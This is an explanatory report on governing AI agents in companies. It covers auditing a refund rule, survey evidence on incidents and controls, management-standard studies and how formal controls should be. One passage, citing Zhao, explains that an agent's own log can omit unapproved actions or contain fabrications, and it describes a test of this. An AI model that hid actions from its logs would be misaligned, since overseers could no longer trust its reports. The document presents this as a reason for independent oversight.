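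Nordqvist points out that the other 60% may have responded to their incidents with training, software changes or existing controls. Railway's most useful change was to its software, and a company in its position could truthfully tell IBM that its AI policy had stayed the same. If a team bypassed a good rule, the company should enforce the rule, and rewriting it might achieve nothing. Some incidents may also have reached the board because the rules required staff to report them, in which case that part of the framework worked.

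Doing nothing is harder to defend if the company keeps adding agents. When organisations in the survey want to deploy AI faster than their governance allows, 56% continue within agreed risk limits and 33% wait until it is ready. A company that continues may launch several more agents with the same weakness while it investigates the first.

A new policy doesn't prove that the failure was fixed either, since a company can write one without changing any agent's permissions. The retailer's board would learn more by asking whether the same failure could happen again, in this agent or another, and requesting test results.

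## Auditing whether the governance works

To judge whether the retailer's framework works, an auditor has to find out whether the written rules changed what the agents did. A good way to start is to check one rule against the records of what the agents did. The €150 limit on refunds suits this because several systems record payments.

### Making the claim testable

"Managers approve all large refunds" is too vague to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what a claim must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The retailer's claim might read:

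> From 1 to 30 September, the refund agent never raised the total refunded on an order, including store credit, above €150 unless a customer service manager had first approved that amount for that order (refund rule, version 2).

The records are the payment service's list of approvals and the finance department's ledger. A single unapproved refund above the limit contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the ledger contains every refund and that each one complied. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. The refund team should agree to these records and criteria before the auditor opens the ledger, because otherwise it may later argue that store credit never counted as a refund.

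### Four checks on the refund rule

The auditor first checks that the rule exists, that someone with authority approved it, and that this version applied throughout September. The managers who approve refunds should know the limit. If the written limit is €150 but the limit in the payment service's settings is €500, the auditor has a finding before examining any refunds.

Then the auditor submits refunds on test orders to check whether the system enforces the rule, because software can behave differently from what its settings specify.

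| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of €150 | Paid | Paid |
| One refund of €151 | Held | Held |
| Two refunds of €100 on one order | Second one held | Second one held |
| €100 to a card, then €60 in store credit on the same order | Store credit held | Store credit paid |
| Approval for €200, then a request for €300 on that order | Held again | Held again |
| No response for two working days | Goes to the deputy | Went to the deputy |

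The payment service doesn't count store credit toward the limit, although the rule requires it to. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) suggests rating each control as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the evidence. The limit is partially supported, whereas a yes-or-no checklist might have recorded only that it exists.

To see whether the rule applied to real customers, the auditor starts from the ledger, because a refund that skipped approval wouldn't be on the list of approvals. Suppose the ledger shows 231 orders on which the agent's refunds passed €150 in September, and the payment service has approvals for 220 of them. A program can compare every entry in the two lists. Of the 11 orders without approval, eight passed the limit through store credit, as expected from the test. Two date from an afternoon when the approval screen was down, and nobody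 can explain the last one.

A person has to read the approvals, so the auditor takes a random sample of 60 from the 220 and checks that each approver was a customer service manager, that the approval came before the payment, and that the order and amount match. If all 60 pass, the fault rate among the 220 is probably below 5%. The auditor should pick the cases, because a team asked for examples will tend to send tidy ones. Even a perfect record shows only that somebody used a manager's account to approve a refund. According to Zhao, such records can't show what the approver understood, so the retailer still needs to put wrong refunds in the queue occasionally to learn whether managers read them.

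Finally, the auditor looks at exceptions. The two refunds during the outage should have a note from that afternoon giving the reason and the name of whoever allowed them. The note shows that somebody took responsibility for departing from the rule, rather than the team simply bypassing it. A record with no exceptions would also be suspicious in a month with an outage.

The same check works for launches. In the retailer's register, the refund agent's current version dates from 3 March and its last assessment from 10 March. So the agent paid refunds for a week before anyone assessed the new version, and an auditor would ask who allowed that.

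The verdict on the September claim is "contradicted". Customers may well have been owed all 11 refunds, and about 95% of the orders above the limit went through approval. But the retailer now knows it has to correct how the service counts store credit, which it could not have learned from the written rule.

### Records the agent does not write

The refund agent's own log plays almost no part in these checks. Zhao explains why with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The log's signatures are valid, but they protect only the entries that were written. It is impossible to tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

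Zhao also proves in general that nobody can tell from an agent's log alone whether it took only approved actions. The log would be identical if the agent had also taken an unapproved action and left it out. The auditor therefore needs a second record, from a system that the agent and its team don't control, and the proof assumes that this record is accurate.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Zhao cites a test in which an agent's harness kept a log about itself, protected by a hash chain, a technique that exposes later changes to a log. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters had inserted, but a log kept outside the harness revealed all of them. Zhao has not yet tested the full audit method.

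Approvals need a second record too. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a permission for it.

The register has the same weakness as the agent's log, because an auditor who samples only from the register will never pick an unapproved agent. The auditor should therefore also pick some agents from supplier invoices and active access keys, and check whether the register lists them.

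### Internal audit, outside assurance and certification

The retailer could have its own auditors do this work, hire an outside firm, or seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

| | Internal audit | Outside assurance review | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside the agent's team, but inside the company | Outside the company, which pays the fee | Outside the company, which pays the fee |
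| Scope | Whatever the board or its audit committee asks for | The claims and period in the contract | The management system, in the parts of the business the company chose |
| What it can miss | Faults that senior managers would rather not hear about | Anything the contract leaves out | A badly behaved agent within a well-documented system |

An internal auditor knows the business and can easily return to check again. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that auditors at companies developing the most advanced AI examine unredacted reports of adversarial tests and logs of attacks that the defences blocked. The retailer's auditors could likewise review the refunds that the payment service refused, because several similar near misses may indicate a weakness.

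An outside firm has less to fear from the retailer's managers, though it may hope they will hire it again. Zhao notes that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner also checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job. If the screening agent's vendor refuses to share its logs, the firm may have to decline or examine a narrower claim.

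A certifier would check the records the standard requires and might never submit a test refund. But the yearly visit gives the retailer a reason to keep doing its internal audits, which a busy company could otherwise neglect.

An auditor's independence depends on its tools and evidence as well as on whether it is outside the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading each audit of an agent on who carries it out, which model the auditor's tools use (tools that use the agent's model may share its faults), and whose records it relies on. In the paper's mathematical model, an internal audit that uses the audited agent's model family and the provider's logs finds nothing in the worst case. That result follows from the paper's assumptions about evidence, so it doesn't measure how real audits perform. Still, an internal auditor with the finance ledger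 may learn more than an outside firm that accepts the refund team's logs.

### What companies report about reviews and audits

According to Neely's summary of EY US's September 2026 survey, 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions.

The 92% appears to count organisations that found any problem, however small, and an organisation that carries out many reviews will almost certainly find one. If each deployment had a 12% chance of a problem, an organisation that reviewed 20 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The summary doesn't give the number of organisations that use such reviews. EY sells assurance services, and the lead article on the survey, by Jackson and McLain (2026), *AI governance has entered its next phase*, appears in the assurance section of its website. The more useful finding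 is that reviews changed decisions, because a company gains little from a review that always ends in approval. Neely suggests asking when an assurance review last changed a decision.

In the same survey, 47% of respondents knew that their organisation had bypassed governance, which could mean one rushed launch or a weekly habit. An auditor can find out which by comparing launch dates with assessment dates, as with the refund agent. According to Neely, 26% said they couldn't detect unapproved agents, so at roughly a quarter of these large companies an auditor could not assume the register was complete.

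Audits also catch mistakes that have already reached the public. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) describes a survey in which just over a quarter of executives said an audit had caught such a mistake. This is some evidence that audits work, although they caught these mistakes only after customers had been affected.

In Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), 78% of the leaders surveyed lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit. Among those at organisations still piloting AI, 7% were very confident, compared with 74% at organisations that had fully integrated it. The report says that fully integrated organisations are ten times more likely to pass such an audit. The survey can't show this, because it recorded leaders' expectations and nobody audited their organisations. Fully integrated organisations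 may have better controls, or their leaders may simply be more confident.

Other answers in the survey are easier to verify. One in five organisations had a practised response plan for AI failures, which an auditor could check by asking for the date of the last exercise. 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, which leaves internal auditors without agreed criteria to audit against. Grant Thornton (2026) also found that 68% of insurers said their controls exist but the evidence is scattered across teams and tools. These insurers might fail an audit even if their controls work.

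### Rules on paper and work as before

Sociologists call the gap between written rules and daily work decoupling. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because regulators, customers and peers expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When the rules get in the way, the organisation keeps them for show and lets people carry on as before. On this theory, such an organisation also avoids close inspection, since an inspector might notice the gap. The audit can then become a formality in which a friendly reviewer reads the policy and signs off.

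The retailer might do this without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a large customer requires its suppliers to have an AI framework, and the legal department writes one in a fortnight. The customer is satisfied, the document goes on the website, and the 60 teams hear about it in a newsletter but get no time to change their agents.

A survey by the software company OneTrust and the publisher ISMG roughly measures how often organisations have a governance framework but don't fully apply it. PPC Land reports that 15% of respondents had a centrally defined framework in full operation, and 40% had one but didn't apply it systematically. Another 30% left governance to individual business units, case by case, and 15% had none. So nearly three-quarters of those with a central framework weren't fully applying it. PPC Land adds the last three groups together and concludes that 85% can't verify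 whether their controls are consistently applied, which is an overstatement because a business unit may verify its own controls.

Some of the 40% may not be cases of decoupling. A company that wrote its framework in spring might still be introducing it in autumn. Danny Manimbo of the assessment firm Schellman takes roughly this view in CIO Dive, saying that most organisations have the basic steps in place and now have to turn separate activities into a working programme. A single survey can't show whether a rule is delayed or nobody means to apply it, but an auditor can find out by repeating the same tests six months later and asking whether anyone received the time, money or authority to fix what failed.

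Workarounds by employees are a separate case. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) also reports that 91% of executives said their organisation has such policies. Some of these workarounds could be decoupling, if managers know about them and look away. But staff may also dodge a rule that managers want to enforce, as teams do when approvals are slow. Stricter auditing alone would mostly teach those staff to hide their workarounds better.

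### What happened with older management standards

If decoupling were universal, adopting a management standard would not affect results. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on this, but older standards of the same type are old enough to study.

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to adopt a standard, so certified companies might do better because the standard improved them or because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) describe a similar disagreement over ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. Some people credit it with better quality and productivity, while others think it is too generic to improve anything, though useful as a signal of good management. The 2005 study followed listed US manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and found that financial performance improved after companies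 decided to seek certification, but the size and timing of the gain depended on which uncertified companies were used for comparison. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters in California with similar non-adopters and found that adopters were more likely to survive, and that the surviving adopters grew faster.

Safety is closer to the purpose of governing agents. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and like ISO/IEC 42001, it required processes but did not guarantee results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect.

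The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek certification, based on their recorded characteristics, and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose both groups started with ten cases a year, and the certified group fell to 7.2 while the other fell to nine. The drop to nine would probably have happened anyway, so only the further drop from nine to 7.2, a 20% reduction, is attributed to the standard. The study's actual estimate was also 20%, and 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

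Matching can't account for everything. A new factory manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and repair the guardrails, and matching would attribute the effect of the repairs to the certificate. The sample was also fairly small. BSI, which sells certification, puts it at roughly 300 certified workplaces in *Prioritizing people*. Studies in other countries have had less favourable results.

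*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified US manufacturers and found greater safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability than would otherwise have been expected. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that trouble in one step quickly affected the next. A company whose agents read one another's records has operations of this kind. Common rules may therefore help such a company more than one with a few separate agents, but a study of factories can't confirm this.

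The analogy suggests that a standard about processes can improve results even when some adopters treat it as paperwork, but it gives no reason to expect a 20% fall in agents' errors. Workplace hazards change more slowly than agents do. A press that passed inspection in March is usually the same press in June, while the screening agent may have a new model. Employers also have a financial reason to prevent injuries, because they pay for lost time and insurance. The retailer loses almost nothing when its agent wrongly rejects an applicant, so it has less reason to take a rule about rejections seriously once it is certified.

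The safety researchers also had a count of harm that many workplaces had kept in the same way for years. Nobody yet has such a count for agents. To repeat the study for agents, researchers would need figures such as wrong refunds per thousand, from certified companies and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. The companies would have to count the errors found by checking a random sample. If they counted only reported errors, a company that started looking harder for errors would seem to get worse.

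## What formal controls cost and bring, and how formal to be

Companies have to decide how formal their controls should be, but they lack reliable counts of their agents' errors. Surveys suggest that governance often delays AI projects, and that organisations with more control over their agents report better results. But companies choose their own controls, so it is hard to tell whether the controls caused the better results.

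### The case for staying informal

Suppose the retailer has only three agents. One drafts product descriptions, one sorts suppliers' emails into folders, and one handles refunds. Their owners know one another and would hear about each other's problems over lunch.

Most of what these agents do is easy to undo. An editor can correct a description, and anyone can move a misfiled email. Refunds are riskier, but an engineer can set a payment limit in an afternoon, and it will work as well as one required by a company-wide framework.

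People close to the work also know things that a central team doesn't. The customer service manager may have heard that a certain kettle starts to leak after six months, so a suspicious-looking complaint about a leak is probably genuine. The manager can correct the agent's instructions that day, whereas a committee would first have to learn about the fault.

The company can also extend routines it already has. Gartner's Chris Mixter takes this view, and CIO Dive quotes him as saying that most of what companies need to do to secure AI is already familiar. Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025), in *CISO Edge*, also written for Gartner, argue that most of AI's cybersecurity risks need no new set of controls. They accept that dedicated AI security rules help establish basic controls, but warn that such rules can make security less effective and less efficient. They advise companies to expand their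 existing security governance.

For the refund agent, existing routines would cover a good deal.

| Existing routine | What it does for the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review of access rights | Removes permissions the agent no longer needs | Whether the agent uses its other permissions sensibly |
| Second person approves software changes | Catches a careless change to the agent's instructions | Changes that a supplier makes to the model |
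| Spending limits | Cap what the agent can pay | Customers the agent wrongly refuses |
| Backups | Restore records the agent has damaged | Money the agent has already paid out |

Mixter and Walls and colleagues write about security, but some of these gaps have little to do with it. A screening agent could have flawless access controls and still reject good candidates from one group. In *Governance Challenges and Solutions for AI Agents*, another Gartner publication, Sicular (2025) agrees that established approaches apply to agents, but also sees new problems in how agents behave, how they affect one another and how people work with them. The retailer's three agents exchange no data, so it can mostly ignore the risk that they will affect one another.

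Staying informal doesn't have to mean writing nothing down. Mixter told the same audience that companies should make tradeoffs between security and speed explicit, agree on them, and document why they decided against a safeguard. At the retailer, a short note would do:

> The description agent writes drafts, and an editor publishes them. We don't keep a log of its searches because it can only reach product data. We will reconsider if anyone wants to let it publish. (A. Lind, online shop, 4 May)

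The note takes five minutes to write. If Lind leaves, whoever wants to let the agent publish will know that the current arrangement depends on an editor.

### What formality costs

A framework takes staff time, and some of it is the same whether an organisation has three agents or 60. Suppose a team that works alone spends 60 hours a year per agent on setting limits, testing and reading logs. With shared rules and tests, it needs only 30 hours per agent, but someone has to spend 600 hours a year maintaining them and the register.

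| Agents | Hours a year, each team alone | Hours a year, common framework |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 690 |
| 15 | 900 | 1,050 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 2,400 |

With these invented figures, the framework starts to save time at 20 agents. A simpler framework that took 300 hours to maintain would start to save time at 10. The calculation doesn't include any harm that the framework prevents.

Actual cost figures are scarce. OneTrust's *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025) reports that 98% of organisations planned to increase their governance budgets, by an average of 24%. But a 24% increase could pay for a few hours' work or a new department, depending on the size of the budget.

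Waiting for approval may take more staff time than the paperwork. Suppose the retailer launches 20 agents a year, each of which saves 50 hours of work a week, and every launch waits four weeks for approval. Employees will spend 4,000 hours on work the agents could have done, compared with the 2,400 hours the framework takes. If the 12 least risky agents could start at once, employees would spend only 1,600 hours on that work. If reviewers then needed only one week for each of the other eight, the total would fall to 400 hours.

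Such delays seem to be common. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a survey by OneTrust and Sapio Research, conducted in June and July 2026. The 1,200 respondents were senior decision-makers at organisations in eight markets with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year.

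That is a low threshold, because a company with 20 initiatives, each with a 15% chance of delay, would have a 96% chance of at least one delay. The figure also doesn't distinguish a useful delay, in which reviewers found a fault, from a month spent waiting in a queue. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the initiatives governance most often slowed, paused or complicated were autonomous or agentic workflows. Some of that extra scrutiny is probably justified, since agents can do more harm than chatbots.

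Between April and June, IBM (2026) surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI at their organisations, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delays "AI-driven action". This wording could cover both slow project reviews and deliberate delays, such as an approval step that holds a large refund until a manager has looked at it.

Some delays may come from unclear rules. In the same survey, 73% had defined where human oversight is essential, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI are clear and consistently applied. So at least 12% had decided where people must be involved without making it consistently clear who may decide what. In such a company, a request can wait for days because nobody is sure who may approve it.

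Slow approval can also weaken oversight. In OneTrust's survey, as EconoTimes reports, 33% of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI because an approved option would have taken too long. If the retailer's marketing team waits a month and then runs its agent from a private account, the company knows less about its agents than it did before it had a review process. OneTrust sells governance software, so it has an interest in finding that existing governance is too slow, but teams do have an obvious reason to avoid a long wait.

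Applying the same rules to every agent makes these drawbacks worse. Gartner (2026) warns that uniform rules restrict more autonomous agents too little and simple agents too much, and that over-restriction slows work and encourages employees to build agents without approval. At the retailer, for example, a two-page form would be excessive for the description agent and inadequate for the screening agent. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

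### What organisations with more control report

In December 2026, EY (2026) published its first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes, the 1,754 respondents were senior leaders in business and government. Only 6% said their organisation could monitor most or all of its agents, detect faults and recover from them, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

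Parts of this combination are much more common. Real-time oversight covered most or all agents at 52% of organisations, so at least 46% had such oversight but lacked some other part of the chain. Sixty-five percent said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, but this figure is based on what leaders believe, not on measured response times.

Nearly all respondents (99%) reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene. EY didn't ask how serious these were. Among organisations that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77% of those with the full chain of control said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others.

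Organisations with the chain of control were also more willing to let agents act alone. 54% would let them carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of other organisations, and 46% compared with 24% would do so for regulatory filings. This could be an important benefit of the controls, because a company that can quickly detect and reverse a mistake has less need to approve actions in advance. It could also be that organisations keen on agents invest in both autonomy and controls. In IBM's survey of AI leaders, those whose organisations reported the strongest results were nearly four times as likely as the rest to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. They were also more likely to let AI outputs trigger actions autonomously (96% compared with 40%).

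The second main source on results is IBM's study of 2,000 technology executives, also done with Oxford Economics. IBM (2026) found that organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents (unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct) in the past year. About nine of the 54 (17%) were severe, taking more than four hours to contain. Of these, 37% led to data exposure or a security breach and 33% caused failures that spread to other systems. Organisations that build controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance.

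### How far to trust these comparisons

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap in EY's survey. Six per cent of 1,754 organisations is about 105, which leaves 1,649 in the other group. If every organisation in both groups had seen a wrong action, and EY had selected its respondents at random, the standard error of the 15-point gap would be √(0.77 × 0.23/105 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,649), or about 4.3 points. The true gap would then probably lie between 7 and 23 points. If only half of each group had seen a wrong action, the range would widen to between 3 and 27 points.

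A more serious problem is that the organisations chose their own controls. A well-run company with good engineers may both monitor its agents closely and build agents that make fewer mistakes. The same respondent also reported both the controls and the results, and an optimistic leader will tend to describe both favourably.

Whether an organisation stopped "every" wrong action also depends on how many there were. If two companies' controls each stop 95% of wrong actions, a company with five wrong actions has a 77% chance of stopping them all (0.95⁵), while a company with nine has a 63% chance (0.95⁹). A difference in the number of wrong actions could therefore produce almost the whole gap, even if EY's chain of control made no difference to how many took effect.

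Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company with poor monitoring might catch three wrong actions, miss ten others and honestly report that it stopped every one it saw. If this happens often, EY's figures understate the benefit of the controls.

IBM's incident count has the same weakness. Suppose two companies each have 100 wrong actions a year, and one notices 30 of them while the other notices 80. If the second company's controls then halve its wrong actions to 50, it will notice 40 and still report more incidents than the first.

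The average of 54 incidents suggests that companies count only a small part of what goes wrong. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the full report on the survey, states that companies expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, a 38% increase, so the average today is about 1,200. It also assumes that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. Even at 100 decisions a day for 250 days a year, 1,200 agents would make 30 million decisions, and 54 incidents would be fewer than two per million. Agents almost certainly make mistakes more often than that, so most mistakes must go unnoticed or be too small for anyone to record.

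The 25% is also hard to interpret because IBM's press release doesn't specify whether it is per organisation or per agent, and IBM found that organisations with built-in controls deploy 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance. If it is per organisation, a company with manual governance might have 100 agents and 60 incidents, while one with built-in controls has 1,600 agents and 45 incidents, which is a 95% lower rate per agent. Controls alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two groups probably also differ in what their agents do or in what they count as an incident. The organisations with built-in controls also had 18% higher operating margins, so they may have had more money for engineers.

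Neither comparison quite tests formal frameworks against ad hoc oversight. IBM's report includes policy documents and approval committees, which are typical of a formal framework, among the methods that can't keep up with agents. An engineer who adds a payment limit without telling anyone has built control into a system, but this is still ad hoc. EY's measure is closer to a framework because it requires coverage of most or all agents, which separate teams would struggle to achieve, but it measures what an organisation can do, not whether it has written rules.

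EY and IBM both sell related services, so they benefit if companies believe that controls are worthwhile. Oxford Economics worked on both of their surveys, which makes the two less independent than they seem. KPMG, which also sells advice, found a similar association between governance and performance in a February 2026 survey of more than 1,750 leaders, but EconoTimes points out that the survey did not establish that governance caused the better results.

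The results make it more likely that controls help, particularly because studies of older management standards also found improvements. But these results are weak evidence of how much controls help. They also come mostly from large organisations, so they are of little use to a company with three agents, or even 60.

### A study that could show cause

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. An insurer or a business association could recruit 200 companies that want help with governing their agents, then assign them at random to four groups of 50:

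| Group | Common written rules | Limits enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

After a year, every company would receive both. Because the companies would not choose their group, well-run ones would be about equally common in all four. The design would also separate the effect of common rules from the effect of software, which the surveys mix. The companies in groups 3 and 4 would keep whatever checks their teams already did, so the trial would compare a framework with ordinary ad hoc oversight.

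Outside reviewers would check a random sample of agent actions from every company, without knowing which group the company was in, instead of counting reported incidents. To measure the drawbacks of the rules as well as the benefits, the researchers would also record how long each launch waited for approval and search invoices and access keys for unapproved agents.

Such a trial would need a large but feasible sample. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong without common rules, and the rules reduce this to 0.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the reviewers would need to check about 22,000 actions from each group of 100 companies, with and without common rules, or 220 per company. At two minutes each, this would take just under 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The number of actions needed would in practice be higher, perhaps several times higher, because errors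 cluster in particular companies and agents.

It would probably be harder to persuade 200 companies to open their records to outsiders, and half of them to wait a year for common rules. Companies that agreed might also be more careful than most. And the trial would reveal little about rare disasters such as a deleted database, because even 200 companies might have only one or two between them in a year.

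### How formal to be

Until someone runs a trial like this, each company has to use its own judgement. The number of agents matters, but some features warrant a common rule even in a small company.

| Feature | Why a team's own checks may fail | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action, or the people it affects are unlikely to complain | The team may never hear about its mistakes | A risk assessment and checks on outcomes by someone outside the team |
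| The agent pays money or changes live systems without approval | The harm may be done before anyone looks | A limit in software, which someone has tested |
| Several agents share a model, a key or each other's records | Each team sees only part of a fault | A shared register and a single place to report incidents |
| Owners change jobs often or don't know one another | Knowledge of the agent leaves with its owner | A named owner and a deputy |
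| A law or a customer requires evidence | People's memories won't satisfy an inspector | Logs and written decisions, kept for a set time |

A company with only one of these features needs a rule on that point and can leave the rest to its teams.

Gartner's classification can help organisations decide how strict the rules for an agent should be. It has four levels: agents that only read and summarise, agents that draft or recommend, agents that act after a person approves each action, and agents that act alone within limits. Gartner suggests light controls such as access limits and usage logs for the lowest level, and continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown and rapid reversal for the highest.

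Many agents don't fit into one level. The retailer's refund agent acts alone up to €150 and needs approval above that, so the company should classify each type of action separately. An agent at a low level can also pose a serious risk. One that only summarises applications for a recruiter would fall into the lowest level, but a lukewarm summary could keep an applicant from being hired. Gartner acknowledges that the output of agents that draft or recommend can sway the people who read it, and advises companies to test its quality and train users. The retailer should do the same for agents that summarise applications.

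The arrangements below for the retailer at three sizes are a judgement based on this section's reasoning. No study has found that a company should change its approach at 15 agents or at 60.

| | 3 agents | 15 agents | 60 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | One shared page | A register with owners and permissions | A register connected to the login systems |
| Risk assessment | A short note for each agent | The same questions for every agent, with answers checked by another team | The same, with more tests for high-risk agents |
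| Limits | Each team sets its own in software | Common limits on payments and customer data | Common limits, plus rules that follow data between agents |
| Checks on actions | Each team chooses | The same sampling method, with results sent to one person | The same, plus regular internal audits |
| Extra staff time | Almost none | About a day a week | At least two days a week, plus auditors |

The retailer can remain largely informal with three agents if they draft descriptions, sort emails and handle refunds. If it replaces the email agent with the one that screens job applicants, it still has three agents but needs formal rules for one of them. Someone has to count outcomes for different groups, a recruiter has to confirm rejections, and the contract has to require notice of model changes. If the retailer hires in the EU, the law's duties for high-risk systems do not depend on how many agents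 it has.

At 15 agents, the owners probably no longer all know one another. Three agents form only three pairs in which one could affect the other, so one person can keep track of them all. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, and although most will never exchange data, someone has to know which ones do. Under the earlier assumptions, a simple framework that takes 300 hours a year to maintain would also save a little time, with a total of 750 hours compared with 900 for separate teams.

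The retailer should introduce common rules before its fifteenth agent if it sees signs of trouble sooner. Good reasons to do so include an incident in which nobody knew who owned the agent, two teams finding the same fault independently, or the arrival of the first agent that acts on another agent's records.

With 60 agents, the retailer has 1,770 possible pairs, too many for owners to cover through informal contact. It now needs most of a formal framework, including common limits, shutdown drills, audits and software that blocks unregistered agents. It should still let its least risky agents start as soon as a team has registered them, because the long wait for approval would otherwise be the framework's largest drawback.

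Some informal habits remain useful at this size. For organisations with large numbers of agents, Gartner (2026) recommends training and a community of practice, in which employees share what they have learnt about managing agents. The customer service manager can keep reading refund conversations on Fridays, since a central team would probably not notice the leaking kettle.

The retailer should also be willing to remove rules. Suppose it reviews 40 low-risk agents before launch and none of the reviews changes anything. By the rule of thumb for clean samples, up to about 7.5% of such reviews could still find a problem. For agents whose mistakes an editor can correct, the retailer could reasonably accept that risk and drop the review. For agents that pay customers or reject applicants, it should keep the review and check whether the reviewers are looking hard enough.
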